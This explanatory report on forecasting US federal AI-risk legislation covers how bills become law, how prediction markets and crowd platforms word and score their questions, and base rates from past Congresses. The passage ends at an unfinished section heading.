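# Forecasting whether a government will enact binding AI-risk rules within a year, and how lobbying changes the forecast

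## Binding AI rules and probability forecasts: the basics

Forecasting AI regulation means estimating the probability that a government will adopt a certain kind of rule by a certain date. The rules covered here require companies to reduce the risk of serious harm from artificial intelligence, such as a large cyberattack, help with making a biological weapon, or a system that its operators can no longer stop. They apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most published forecasts concern the United States federal government and look about a year ahead. Making a forecast requires some knowledge of how rules come into force and a little arithmetic.

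### What makes a rule binding

A binding AI-risk rule is a legal requirement, backed by a penalty or other enforcement, that makes a private developer or deployer of AI act to prevent serious harm. A deployer puts an AI system to use, whether or not it built the system. The definition excludes promises, however detailed. It also excludes laws that only fund safety research, because they don't require companies to do anything.

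The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill pending in the House of Representatives, has both the duty and the penalty. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies with very large AI systems would have to keep the ability to shut them down and would have to report certain incidents within 15 days. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

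The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Some pending bills would require much the same, but no court can fine a company for missing the accord's deadlines. President Trump called the accord morally binding and stressed self-regulation, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) from the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Even if every signatory kept its commitments, the accord would not make a forecasting question about binding rules resolve Yes.

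### Four routes to a binding rule

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over his veto. As of 4 December 2026, no US federal statute imposes safety duties on frontier developers. A permitting law signed the day before could be mistaken for one. The Associated Press article *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that, under this law, regulators will make new data centers plan to pay for their added electricity demand or build their own power supply. That requirement binds part of the AI industry, but its purpose is to keep electricity bills from rising.

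An executive order is a written presidential directive to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only where an existing statute gives the president that power. Under a June 2026 order, the government asks companies to give it up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). *Trump's new AI executive order* (Williams, 2026) describes the process as voluntary, so the order does not meet the definition of a binding rule.

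Agencies can also use laws that Congress passed long ago, sometimes for quite different purposes, to issue a general rule or an order to a single company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked export controls against Anthropic, which had to cut off access to its latest models until informal talks ended the restriction a few weeks later, as Ramzanali and Lenhart recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). The restriction legally bound a frontier developer while it lasted, so it might count in a forecast question about "a legally binding requirement" but not in one about "a new law".

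State law has moved furthest, with frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart write that the California and New York laws require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to state officials, and that Illinois will soon require them to hire independent auditors. The United States therefore already has modest binding rules, so a forecast depends a good deal on whether the question is limited to federal rules.

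Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from going beyond the federal standard, or a floor, which displaces only weaker state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts at preemption over the past year have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. Disagreement over preemption also delays federal safety bills. At a panel that Keith covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), the head of a technology trade association asked for one harmonized national approach, while a Republican legislator from Utah objected to a proposed three-year bar on state rules, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." If a federal act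 imposed a new safety duty and cancelled stricter state duties on the same day, a forecasting question about only the federal duty would still resolve Yes.

### How a bill becomes federal law

Congress has two chambers, the House with 435 members and the Senate with 100. The steps below come from *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress. The service cautions that many bills do not follow the usual sequence.

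1. Committee. A member introduces the bill, and the chamber normally refers it to a committee that handles the subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair chooses among them. If the committee takes a bill up, its members vote on changes at a meeting known as a markup and then decide by majority whether to send the bill to the full chamber.
2. House floor. Leaders of the majority party generally decide which bills get a vote. Most go through a fast procedure with 40 minutes of debate, no floor amendments and a two-thirds requirement. For most others the leaders set special terms, and a simple majority is enough.
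3. Senate floor. No rule lets a simple majority of senators end debate on a bill. A minority can therefore block a vote by threatening to talk on, which is a filibuster. Ending debate, or "cloture", takes three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* adds that opponents usually get at least two chances, once on the motion to take up the bill and again on the bill itself. The final vote then needs only a majority.
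4. Agreement between the chambers. House and Senate must approve identical text. They trade amendments, or appoint a joint conference committee to write a compromise.
5. The president. He has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and Congress rarely manages it. If he does nothing, the bill becomes law after the ten days only if Congress is in session, as a one-page chart by Heitshusen, Manning and Hutchinson notes.

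All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. Any bill left unfinished when that Congress ends expires and must be reintroduced in a later one. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, when the 120th begins. A forecast for the twelve months from 4 December 2026 therefore covers about one month in which current bills can still pass, followed by eleven in which bills must start again in committee.

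The 60-vote threshold will still be an obstacle in the new Congress. Democrats won a Senate majority of 56 to 44 and at least 259 House seats in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Even with every Democrat in favor, a bill would need four Republican senators to end debate. A Senate majority can change this practice, and Chuck Schumer, who will lead the Senate from January, said his caucus would discuss the filibuster "at great length" (reported by the conservative site RedState in *Thune Begs in Humiliating Fashion After Schumer Makes Devastating Announcement*, 2026). Abolishing the filibuster would not remove the president's veto. If every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats alone would be 11 votes short in the Senate and about 31 short in the House.

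Legislation can move faster in a lame-duck session, the period between a November election and the start of the new Congress, when departing members still vote. Congress passed the permitting law in the current one. Senators introduced it in September and voted 73 to 25 to advance it on 9 November, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The House approved it on 1 December with 46 Democratic votes, and Trump signed it two days later. The law followed several years of effort, and the White House had helped broker the deal, as Hindustan Times reported in *Trump signs bipartisan bill to speed up US energy and infrastructure projects*, so it is a poor guide to how quickly Congress could pass a new AI safety bill.

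A must-pass bill is one that Congress passes nearly every year, such as the annual defense authorization. Legislators attach other provisions to it because those provisions then don't need their own floor time or 60 votes. Lau and colleagues report that in November members of both parties were trying to use this year's defense bill to limit AI chip exports. Those limits would chiefly restrict what chip and computing suppliers may sell to Chinese buyers, and would not require frontier developers to make their models safer.

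Outsiders may try to change the result at any of these steps. Lobbying is paid contact with officials to influence policy. In May 2026, for example, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wrote to Connecticut's governor asking him to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lobbyists also support bills, or seek changes to the wording of bills they expect to pass. A super PAC (political action committee) spends money on elections to influence who holds office next. It may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not donate to them.

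### What a probability forecast is

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0% and 100% to a statement that will later turn out true or false, such as "Congress will enact a safety duty for frontier developers by 4 December 2027". Written conditions, called resolution criteria, define what counts as true. A forecaster who answers 10% is claiming that about one in ten of all the events she rates at 10% should happen, which is different from predicting that the law will fail.

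One of the two main sources of published probabilities is the prediction market, such as Kalshi or Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Readers commonly treat a price of 12 cents as a 12% probability. This is only approximate, especially for unlikely events far off. If a contract on a law passing within a year trades at 3 cents, someone betting against the law must tie up 97 cents for a year to earn 3 cents, a return of about 3%. Unless the exchange pays interest, a savings account may earn more, so well-informed traders have little reason to make the bet, and the price can stay higher than they think it should be.

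A platform that pools forecasts, such as Metaculus, asks people for their probabilities directly and combines them with a formula. Participants usually stake reputation, not money. The result depends on the formula. If five people answer 3%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 40%, the median (the middle answer) is 8% and the mean is 13.2%, because the 40% answer raises the mean much more than the median. In a prediction market, the person who answered 40% could move the price only as far as their money and other traders' opposing bets allowed.

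### Base rates, odds and scoring

Forecasters commonly start from a base rate, which is how often the outcome has occurred in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. The trade group that wanted the Connecticut veto counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131, or 11.6%, had become law when it published its analysis that November. With no other information, a forecaster might start by giving a new state AI bill about a 12% chance of becoming law.

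That figure is a poor guide to Congress because it covers AI bills of every kind, and most state legislatures have nothing like the Senate's 60-vote hurdle. It is also the rate for a single bill, whereas forecasting questions are often about whether any bill of a certain type will pass. If ten bills each had a 2% chance of passing and their fates were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. In practice, rival bills on one subject tend to pass or fail for the same reasons, so the true chance is lower.

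Converting a base rate from a probability to odds makes it easier to adjust for news. If the probability is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. An odds multiplier is the factor by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds. A multiplier of 2 turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/(2 + 9), or 18%. A multiplier of one half gives 1 to 18, or about 5%. Doubling the probability itself would give nearly the same answer at 10%, but at 60% it would give an impossible 120%. Doubling the odds at 60% gives 75%.

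A multiplier is how many times more often the evidence appears when the outcome follows than when it doesn't. In a hypothetical example, a committee approves a safety bill in 60% of the years that end with a law and 30% of the years that end without one, so news of committee approval has a multiplier of 60/30, or 2. Forecasters can multiply several of these together, but only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Two multipliers of 2, applied to the odds, would raise a probability of 10% to 31%. But press coverage of a hearing adds little to the evidence from the hearing itself, so doubling the odds for each would make the forecast too high.

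Once the date has passed, a forecast is usually graded by its Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the law fails (0.1 squared) and 0.81 if it passes (0.9 squared). Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. If the real chance is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% can expect an average score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, while saying either 0% or 20% would give a worse average of 0.10. This gap is small and takes many resolved questions to show up. If a single law fails to pass, a forecaster who said 0% gets a perfect score and beats the one who correctly said 10%.

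## What existing forecasts ask, what they say and how they have turned out

The 2025 questions about whether federal AI law would be enacted resolved No after crowds had given enactment a chance of a few percent, so the crowds' scores are nearly perfect but are weak evidence of skill. Probabilities on the 2026 questions have been higher, as high as 32% in March, and should be more informative once the questions close at the end of December. They are hard to compare, however, because the platforms define an AI safety law differently.

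### The main questions

Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* has the most forecasters, 820, and they gave a 21% chance on 26 July 2026. It is part of a forecasting contest tied to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which probably explains the turnout. The question resolves Yes if the federal government enacts a law or executive order during 2026 that places at least one new safety requirement on a private developer or deployer of AI models, such as mandatory risk assessments, incident reports or access controls. The requirement must apply because of the model's general capability, not because of a particular application, audience or type of content. Rules on privacy, copyright or federal purchasing don't count.

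Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a question with the same criteria, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, which resolves however Metaculus resolves its own. On 9 May, its 34 traders put the chance at 26%.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting project at the policy research organization RAND, asked whether the U.S. federal government would enact legislation that substantively regulates AI before 1 January 2026. Only statutes counted, and they had to mention AI explicitly, create binding requirements and go beyond general technology law. Performance or transparency standards, a banned use, or a compliance system with enforcement powers would have been enough. RAND excluded executive orders, new agency regulations under existing law, research funding and provisions that merely define AI. The crowd's final forecast was 1%, and no qualifying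 law passed before the deadline.

Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* can resolve Yes on a bill that doesn't concern safety or bind a private company. A signed bill counts if it forbids the creation or release of specific AI systems, limits how developers train them, keeps AI out of certain applications or requires human oversight. A defense bill that required a human to approve the decisions of a military AI system might be enough. Polymarket used the same rules for its 2025 contract, which resolved No, according to *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*, a page on Orrery, a site that tracks prediction markets.

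Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION*, the official terms of the exchange's contract, covers products that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A bill qualifies if it bans creating these products, limits their training or bars them from certain uses. It also qualifies if it restricts Americans' use of foreign products or the sale of American ones abroad, but the restriction must single out AI, so a general ban on exports to a country would not count. The 2026 contract was trading at 32% on 15 March, according to *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a listing in the Solflare cryptocurrency wallet.

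Metaculus has a longer-range question on whether a federal law, regulation or executive order will mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. The community forecast was 35% in August 2025, when Metaculus opened a second question, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). That question resolved No, meaning the forecast was no higher than 35% on that date. A much smaller Metaculus question, *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* before 2026, had four forecasters and a probability of 5% in January 2025.

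Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* covers whether federal law will displace state AI law. Six traders had it at 38% on 24 November 2025. Its creator interpreted preemption broadly, so a law that penalized states for regulating AI would count, as would a narrow clause protecting developers in certain circumstances. A law that created a new federal safety duty and explicitly preempted state law would also resolve the market Yes, so the 38% is not the probability that deregulation wins.

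| Question | What must happen | Deadline | Probability and date | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2026 | Statute or order with a safety duty based on general capability | 31 Dec 2026 | 21%, 26 July 2026 | 820 forecasters | Open |
| Manifold, same question | As above | 31 Dec 2026 | 26%, 9 May 2026 | 34 traders, play money | Open |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Statute that regulates AI systems or their development | 1 Jan 2026 | 1% at close | – | No |
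| Polymarket, as tracked by Orrery, 2025 | Signed bill limiting creation, training or use, or requiring human oversight | 31 Dec 2025 | About 0% at close | $128,900 traded | No |
| Polymarket, 2026 | As above | 31 Dec 2026 | 28%, 14 May 2026; 9%, 3 June 2026 | About $99,000 traded | Open |
| Kalshi, 2025 | Bill restricting products that use large language models | 31 Dec 2025 | 1%, 17 Dec 2025 | At least 93,613 contracts | Presumably No |
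| Kalshi, as listed by Solflare, 2026 | As above | 1 Jan 2027 | 32%, 15 Mar 2026 | – | Open |
| Metaculus, 2025 | Federal bill on AI regulation | 1 Jan 2026 | 5%, Jan 2025 | 4 forecasters | Presumably No |
| Metaculus, 2029 | Law, regulation or order mandating safety checks | 20 Jan 2029 | 35%, Aug 2025 | – | Open |
| Manifold, preemption | Statute that explicitly preempts state AI rules | 3 Jan 2027 | 38%, 24 Nov 2025 | 6 traders, play money | Open |

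These probabilities cover periods of very different lengths. One way to compare them is to assume a constant hazard, which is the chance that something happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. A probability p for one period then becomes 1 − (1 − p)^(new length/old length) for another. On 26 July, 158 days of 2026 remained. The 21% on Metaculus would shrink to about 4% by 4 December, with 27 days left. Over a full twelve months, it would be 42%. The 35% for the 2029 question covered 41 months and is equivalent to about 12% a year.

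Some of the large difference between 12% and 42% a year may reflect the events of summer 2026, when the government was intervening in the release of new models. One factor Metaculus listed as raising the probability was a report that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger a release. Forecasters may also have failed to lower their estimates as the year ran out. Someone who enters a contest in January and never returns leaves an estimate for a window that has since shrunk. The hazard also isn't constant, since the annual defense bill usually passes late in the year. The 4% is therefore a rough correction to the July figure and not a forecast for December.

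### Five test cases

Applying the criteria to real measures is the easiest way to see their effect. Dates don't matter here, so each measure can stand for a similar one adopted within the window.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It resolved none of these questions, even though it mentions AI and has penalties. RAND wrote in the background to its question that the act concerns the publication of AI-generated content and does not directly regulate AI systems. A note on *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, a contract listed by the brokerage Robinhood with terms like Kalshi's, gives much the same reason and adds that a ban on creating such images with large language models would have counted.

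A federal law protecting children from AI chatbots could count as AI regulation on some forecasting platforms but not others. Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced such a bill in June (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). New York has enacted a law that bans companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with anyone under 18, such as claiming to be a real person with emotions, and lets the state attorney general sue violators (Associated Press, *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids*, 2026). If Congress copied that law, it would meet RAND's criteria and probably those of Polymarket and Kalshi, which both count limits on use. It would not count on Metaculus, because the duty depends on the audience and the application. A weaker federal law that only required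 chatbot companies to disclose certain facts could still meet RAND's criteria, which include transparency standards, but would be unlikely to count on Polymarket or Kalshi.

Trump's June 2026 order on testing frontier models before release is an easier case because participation is voluntary, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. RAND, Polymarket and Kalshi don't count executive orders. Metaculus can count them, but only if they impose a requirement, and it listed the "watered down" order among the factors lowering the probability. The September executive orders don't count either. They told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and revamped a government website, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

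The June export-control directive to Anthropic is the strangest of the five. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company in a letter dated 12 June to get a license before giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to its two most advanced models. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

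On a plain reading, the directive resolves none of these questions, although it is the only one of the five measures that forced a frontier developer to withdraw a model. In substance, it looks like a Yes on two platforms. It controlled access to specific, highly capable models, which is close to one of Metaculus' own examples, and it restricted the sale of American AI products to foreigners, which is close to Kalshi's export clause. But Lutnick acted by letter under existing law, so there was no new statute or executive order. The Metaculus question was still open at 21% six weeks later.

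Chip export limits may soon test the criteria in practice. Three bills due to go into this year's defense authorization would crack down on chip smuggling, give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports and press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, The Korea Times, 2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed gave it on 3 December, so they could become law while the 2026 markets are still open.

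On most readings the contracts would resolve No, because the duties fall on hardware sellers and do not depend on what any model can do. Kalshi's export clause applies to products that use language models, and its examples refer to AI software. Polymarket's rules leave a little more room for argument. The Korea Times reports that the White House added provisions on Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centers. A trader holding Yes contracts could claim that this "sets limits on how AI systems can be trained". The argument is weak, since the rule would limit who may use the chips, not how anyone trains a model.

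| Measure | Metaculus | RAND | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | No, concerns a type of content | No, regulates publication | No | No, does not regulate language models |
| Federal chatbot law for children | No, depends on audience | Yes | Probably Yes | Probably Yes |
| Voluntary testing order | No, no requirement | No | No | No |
| Export directive to one company | No, neither statute nor order | No | No | No, though the content would fit |
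| Chip limits in a defense bill | No | Probably No | Probably No, open to dispute | Probably No |

Because of these differences, a question that sounds stricter can have the higher probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over some period a statute based on general capability has a 3% chance, a binding executive order 6%, and a federal chatbot law 12%, and that the three are independent. The Metaculus question covers the statute and the order, so its probability is 1 − 0.97 × 0.94, or about 9%. RAND's wording excludes executive orders but covers the statute and the chatbot law, so its probability is 1 − 0.97 × 0.88, or about 15%.

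Traders can miss these distinctions. In May one trader on Manifold replaced an old estimate of 12% with one of 45%. The new figure came from a language model with web access, and the trader bet 20 units of play money on it. The main reason for the change was news that the White House was considering a vetting order, which could have counted. But the trader also cited the progress of the GUARD Act, a Senate bill on chatbot disclosures and age verification, and said its death in committee would weaken the case for Yes. Under the criteria on the market's own page, that bill would almost certainly not count.

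### The record so far

RAND's question resolved No, so its crowd's final forecast of 1% has a Brier score of 0.0001. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows that the crowd had been at 1% since at least 13 August 2025, so the score didn't depend on a last-minute adjustment. The small Metaculus question and Kalshi's 2025 contract presumably resolved No as well, since no law with comparable terms passed that year. If so, the 5% forecast on Metaculus scores 0.0025. Quiver Quantitative, a financial data site, recorded Kalshi's contract at 6% on one earlier day, which would score 0.0036.

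Closing prices are a poor basis for this kind of test. By the last week of December, it is clear that Congress has left for the year without passing an AI law, so a price of 0.1 cents shows only that traders know this. Forecasts made several months ahead are more useful to score, and some of those for the 2026 questions were higher. If all the questions resolve No, Kalshi's 32% in March will score 0.10, Polymarket's 28% in May 0.08, and Metaculus's 21% in July 0.04. If a law passes that satisfies all three, they will score 0.46, 0.52 and 0.62.

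A run of No outcomes is also weak evidence of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Suppose a platform forecasts 5% on every question and someone suspects that the true chance is 10%. Each No is only 1.06 times as likely if the true chance is 5% as it is if the true chance is 10% (0.95/0.90). It would take 43 independent questions, all ending in No, for the evidence to favor 5% over 10% by ten to one. A Yes is stronger evidence when the rival estimates are far apart. If they are 10% and 1%, a Yes favors 10% by a factor of ten, while a No favors 1% by a factor of only 1.1.

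The 2025 questions were not independent, because RAND, Polymarket, Kalshi and Metaculus all asked about the same Congress in the same year. Their four outcomes therefore amount to little more than one observation. It is evidence against forecasts that a federal AI statute was likely in 2025, but it is almost no help in judging whether 1% or 6% was the better forecast. No study seems to score any of these platforms on legislation alone. A good record on elections or economic data would not show that a platform forecasts legislation well, because those questions usually have a scheduled result, whereas most bills fail without a vote.

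The State of AI Report, an annual review, had forecast an executive order against state AI laws, and Trump signed one on 11 December 2025. The order tells the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but judges had yet to rule, so the forecast had only partly come true. The order imposed no safety duty on anyone. Still, it shows that a record of only failed bills is a poor guide to forecasting actions a president can take alone.

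### What a market price is worth

Polymarket's 2026 contract stood at 28% on 14 May and 30% on 18 May. By 3 June it had fallen to 9%, according to *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* on ClearMarket, another tracking site. Total trading since the contract opened had grown only from $98,173 to $99,437. If the two counts are comparable, about $1,300 of trades accompanied the 19-point fall from 28% to 9%, so one person could have caused it.

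Other snapshots also show thin trading. On 18 May, Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* recorded no trades in the contract over the previous 24 hours and only about $1,900 available to trade against. It also listed a seven-point fall in one day alongside a volume figure of $151.51. Even a perfect forecast would earn only a few hundred dollars in a market this small, so a well-informed trader has little reason to study the bills, and the price may depend on whoever traded last.

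Kalshi limits each member's position to $25,000 and bars people with material non-public information about the outcome from trading. In April the Senate banned its own members, officers and staff from trading on prediction markets, according to Can We Still Govern?'s *The Only Thing Congress Has Banned Is Itself, Kinda*. There are good reasons for these bans, but they mean that the people who know whether a committee chair intends to move a bill cannot legally correct the price.

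Traders give up interest while their money is tied up in a bet, which can raise the price of an unlikely event. This can explain only about two cents of the nine-cent price of a bet on an AI safety law on Polymarket on 3 June. A bet against the law cost 91 cents and would pay $1 after 211 days if none passed. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would pay at most about 97.7 cents for that bet, even if she was certain to win, which leaves the bet on a law at 2.3 cents. The other seven cents or so must have come from a real belief that a law might pass, from the lack of trading or from doubts about the market's rules.

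Prices are least informative near zero. Bettors in many markets overpay for long shots, which economists call the favorite-longshot bias, and minimum price steps make small probabilities even harder to read. Kalshi's step is one cent, so that was the lowest positive price its 2025 contract could show, whether the chance was one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Polymarket allows finer steps, but its last trades for 2025 hardly look like forecasts. Struct, which lists individual trades, shows a string of Yes purchases at 0.1 cents, mostly for a total of three to five cents each, while one trader paid $918 for No contracts that could return a profit of about 92 cents. The closing price is therefore poor evidence that the probability was one in a thousand.

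### Who decides the outcome

A trader is betting on the decision of whoever resolves the question, which usually but not always matches what happened. Polymarket settles questions through a system called UMA, in which approved participants propose an outcome and holders of UMA's digital token decide ambiguous cases. The contract names official federal sources but also allows "a consensus of credible reporting". These arrangements have produced large disputes on other subjects. *Can We Still Govern?* mentions more than $200 million in bets that depended on the definition of a "suit".

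Kalshi relies on the Library of Congress to establish which bills have become law, but someone must still judge whether a law's text "prevents" a use of language models. Kalshi can open a review of the outcome at its sole discretion. When RAND's criteria don't cover a case, its own staff decide whether the law fits the spirit of "substantive regulation". The creator of Manifold's preemption market wrote that he expected edge cases. In November 2025, about three weeks before Trump signed the order against state AI laws, he clarified that an executive order would not count. Traders who had bought Yes in the hope of such an order correctly predicted that Trump would sign one, but were wrong that it would count.

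A small risk of this kind can add more to a contract's price than the chance of the event itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true chance of a qualifying bill before the end of December is 2%, the chip limits have a 90% chance of passing, and there is a 5% chance that the people resolving the contract would count them. The contract's fair price is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.05, or about 6.4 cents, and more than two thirds of that comes from the chance that the chip limits pass and are counted. A forecaster should therefore not copy a market price into an estimate for a differently worded question.

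### Forecasts by invited experts

In 2023 Metaculus tried a different method in a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. The roughly 20 participants were AI or policy experts and professional forecasters. The organizers sketched four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how fast AI advanced and how much developers and countries cooperated. Experts then named the developments most likely to lead to each scenario. The organizers used the most important developments, about 20 in all, to derive possible government policies and questions to forecast.

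The organizers wanted to find the policies that would most reduce the risk from AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. To assess policies on computing hardware, for example, they compared two probabilities, 51% and 68%, that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030. A comparison like this can help a legislator decide whether a rule is worth having, but it doesn't measure how likely Congress is to adopt the rule.

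The workshop's numbers are also fragile. Metaculus described them as having "low to moderate resilience", and each was the median of answers from five or six people on average. If six participants answer 5%, 10%, 10%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the median is 20%. If one of the two who said 10% changes their answer to 40%, the median rises to 35%.

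## How often governments enact such rules

Records of past legislation give forecasters a starting point that doesn't depend on a thin market or the guesses of six experts, but the base rate varies more than tenfold depending on what they count. A single bill in Congress has recently had less than a 1% chance a year of becoming law. A single policy, which can move from one bill to another, had about a 4% chance in one well-documented Congress, and a contested issue in Washington had about a 12% chance of some change. Estimates based on the number of calendar years without a federal AI safety law range from about 1% to more than 20%, depending mostly on what the forecaster assumed before looking at the record.

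### Counting bills

Members of the 118th Congress introduced 10,458 bills and 159 joint resolutions (which can also become law) in 2023, according to the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024). They added 5,744 bills and 193 joint resolutions in 2024, according to the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). Of these 16,554 measures, 274 became law, or 1.7%. Since a bill lives for at most two years, a constant hazard would make that about 0.8% a year. (The summary table for 2023 gives 63 new laws, but the list printed with it has only 34, and the official numbering of the laws agrees with the list.)

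The share of measures that Congress completes has fallen because members introduce far more than they used to. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* lists 10,639 measures introduced and 297 completed (2.8%) in 2013–14, and 19,315 introduced and 275 completed (1.4%) in 2023–24. Introductions rose by 82%, while completions fell by only 7%. These totals include simple resolutions, which cannot become law, so the percentages are a little low, but the trend is clear. A forecaster who applied the 2013–14 rate to a bill today would overestimate its chances by about a factor of two.

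Most bills that pass are also very different from an AI safety bill. The National Archives' *Public Laws* lists 66 laws from the 2026 session as of 23 November, and 44 of them are only one or two pages long. One removes restrictions from a parcel of land in Paducah, Kentucky, and another renames a museum of historic trails in Wyoming. Nobody hires lobbyists to stop such bills, so the overall rate probably overstates the chances of a contested bill that no party leader has adopted. None of the 66 titles concerns AI safety, though a long law's title may not cover everything in it.

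Congress also enacts laws unevenly over its two years. Only 34 of the 118th Congress's 274 laws, or 12%, came from its first session, and the National Archives' *118th Congress* lists the other 240 under the second. A forecast for the twelve months from 4 December 2026 mainly covers a first session. If the same pattern held, a bill with a 1.7% chance over the whole Congress would have about a 0.2% chance in its first year, a quarter of what it would have if it were equally likely to pass at any time. The current Congress has been more even, with 72 laws from its first session, according to the National Archives' *119th Congress*, and 66 from its second by early November. The 118th may still be the better guide to 2027, when a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president. Different parties controlled the two chambers in the 118th, and Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills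 in decades* (2024) gives split control as one possible reason for the low output, alongside Republican infighting.

For AI alone, Khan, Rushdi and Akengin collected 150 federal bills from 2017 to August 2025 and recorded how each one ended. Three (2%) passed, none of them about AI safety. Another 89 stalled in committee, 26 saw no action after introduction, and 13 reached a chamber's calendar and stayed there. The researchers don't name the three that passed, so readers can't tell how many bind private companies. They also report an "action rate" of 4.23%, which is not an enactment rate because it includes bills that Congress voted down. It also doesn't match their own totals, which show three bills passed and one declined, or 2.7% of the 150.

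One of the three is probably the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2025). The act is binding, but it applies to people who post intimate images and to platforms, which must remove the images within 48 hours of a complaint. The count of binding AI-risk rules therefore stays at zero.

The 150 bills cannot be all the AI bills of those years. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites 88 federal AI bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, or 269 in those two years alone. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives 173 pieces of legislation for 2019 and 2020 that focused on AI or contained language about it. A definition that wide can raise the apparent success rate, because a defense authorization with one paragraph on AI counts as an AI bill and passes nearly every year. A narrow definition leaves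 out such bills and the AI provisions inside them. Under either definition, the success rate is a poor guide to how often safety duties are enacted.

AI bills that advance also tend to impose few demands on companies. Steptoe's tracker lists two that had passed the House by December 2025. One would have the federal consumer safety agency try out AI in its own work, and the other would have the government assess each year how terrorists might use generative AI. *Local US officials' views* notes that the bills that got through committee by 2023 mainly concerned the government's own use of AI. A forecaster who applies the 2% rate to a bill like the AI Kill Switch Act, which includes a shutdown duty and daily fines, is therefore using a rate based on bills that are much easier to pass.

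Some bills are also not reintroduced after a Congress ends. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) discusses three AI bills from the 118th Congress and reports that sponsors planned to reintroduce only one, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. The number of bills pending in December 2026 is therefore a poor measure of how many the next Congress will consider.

### Counting provisions

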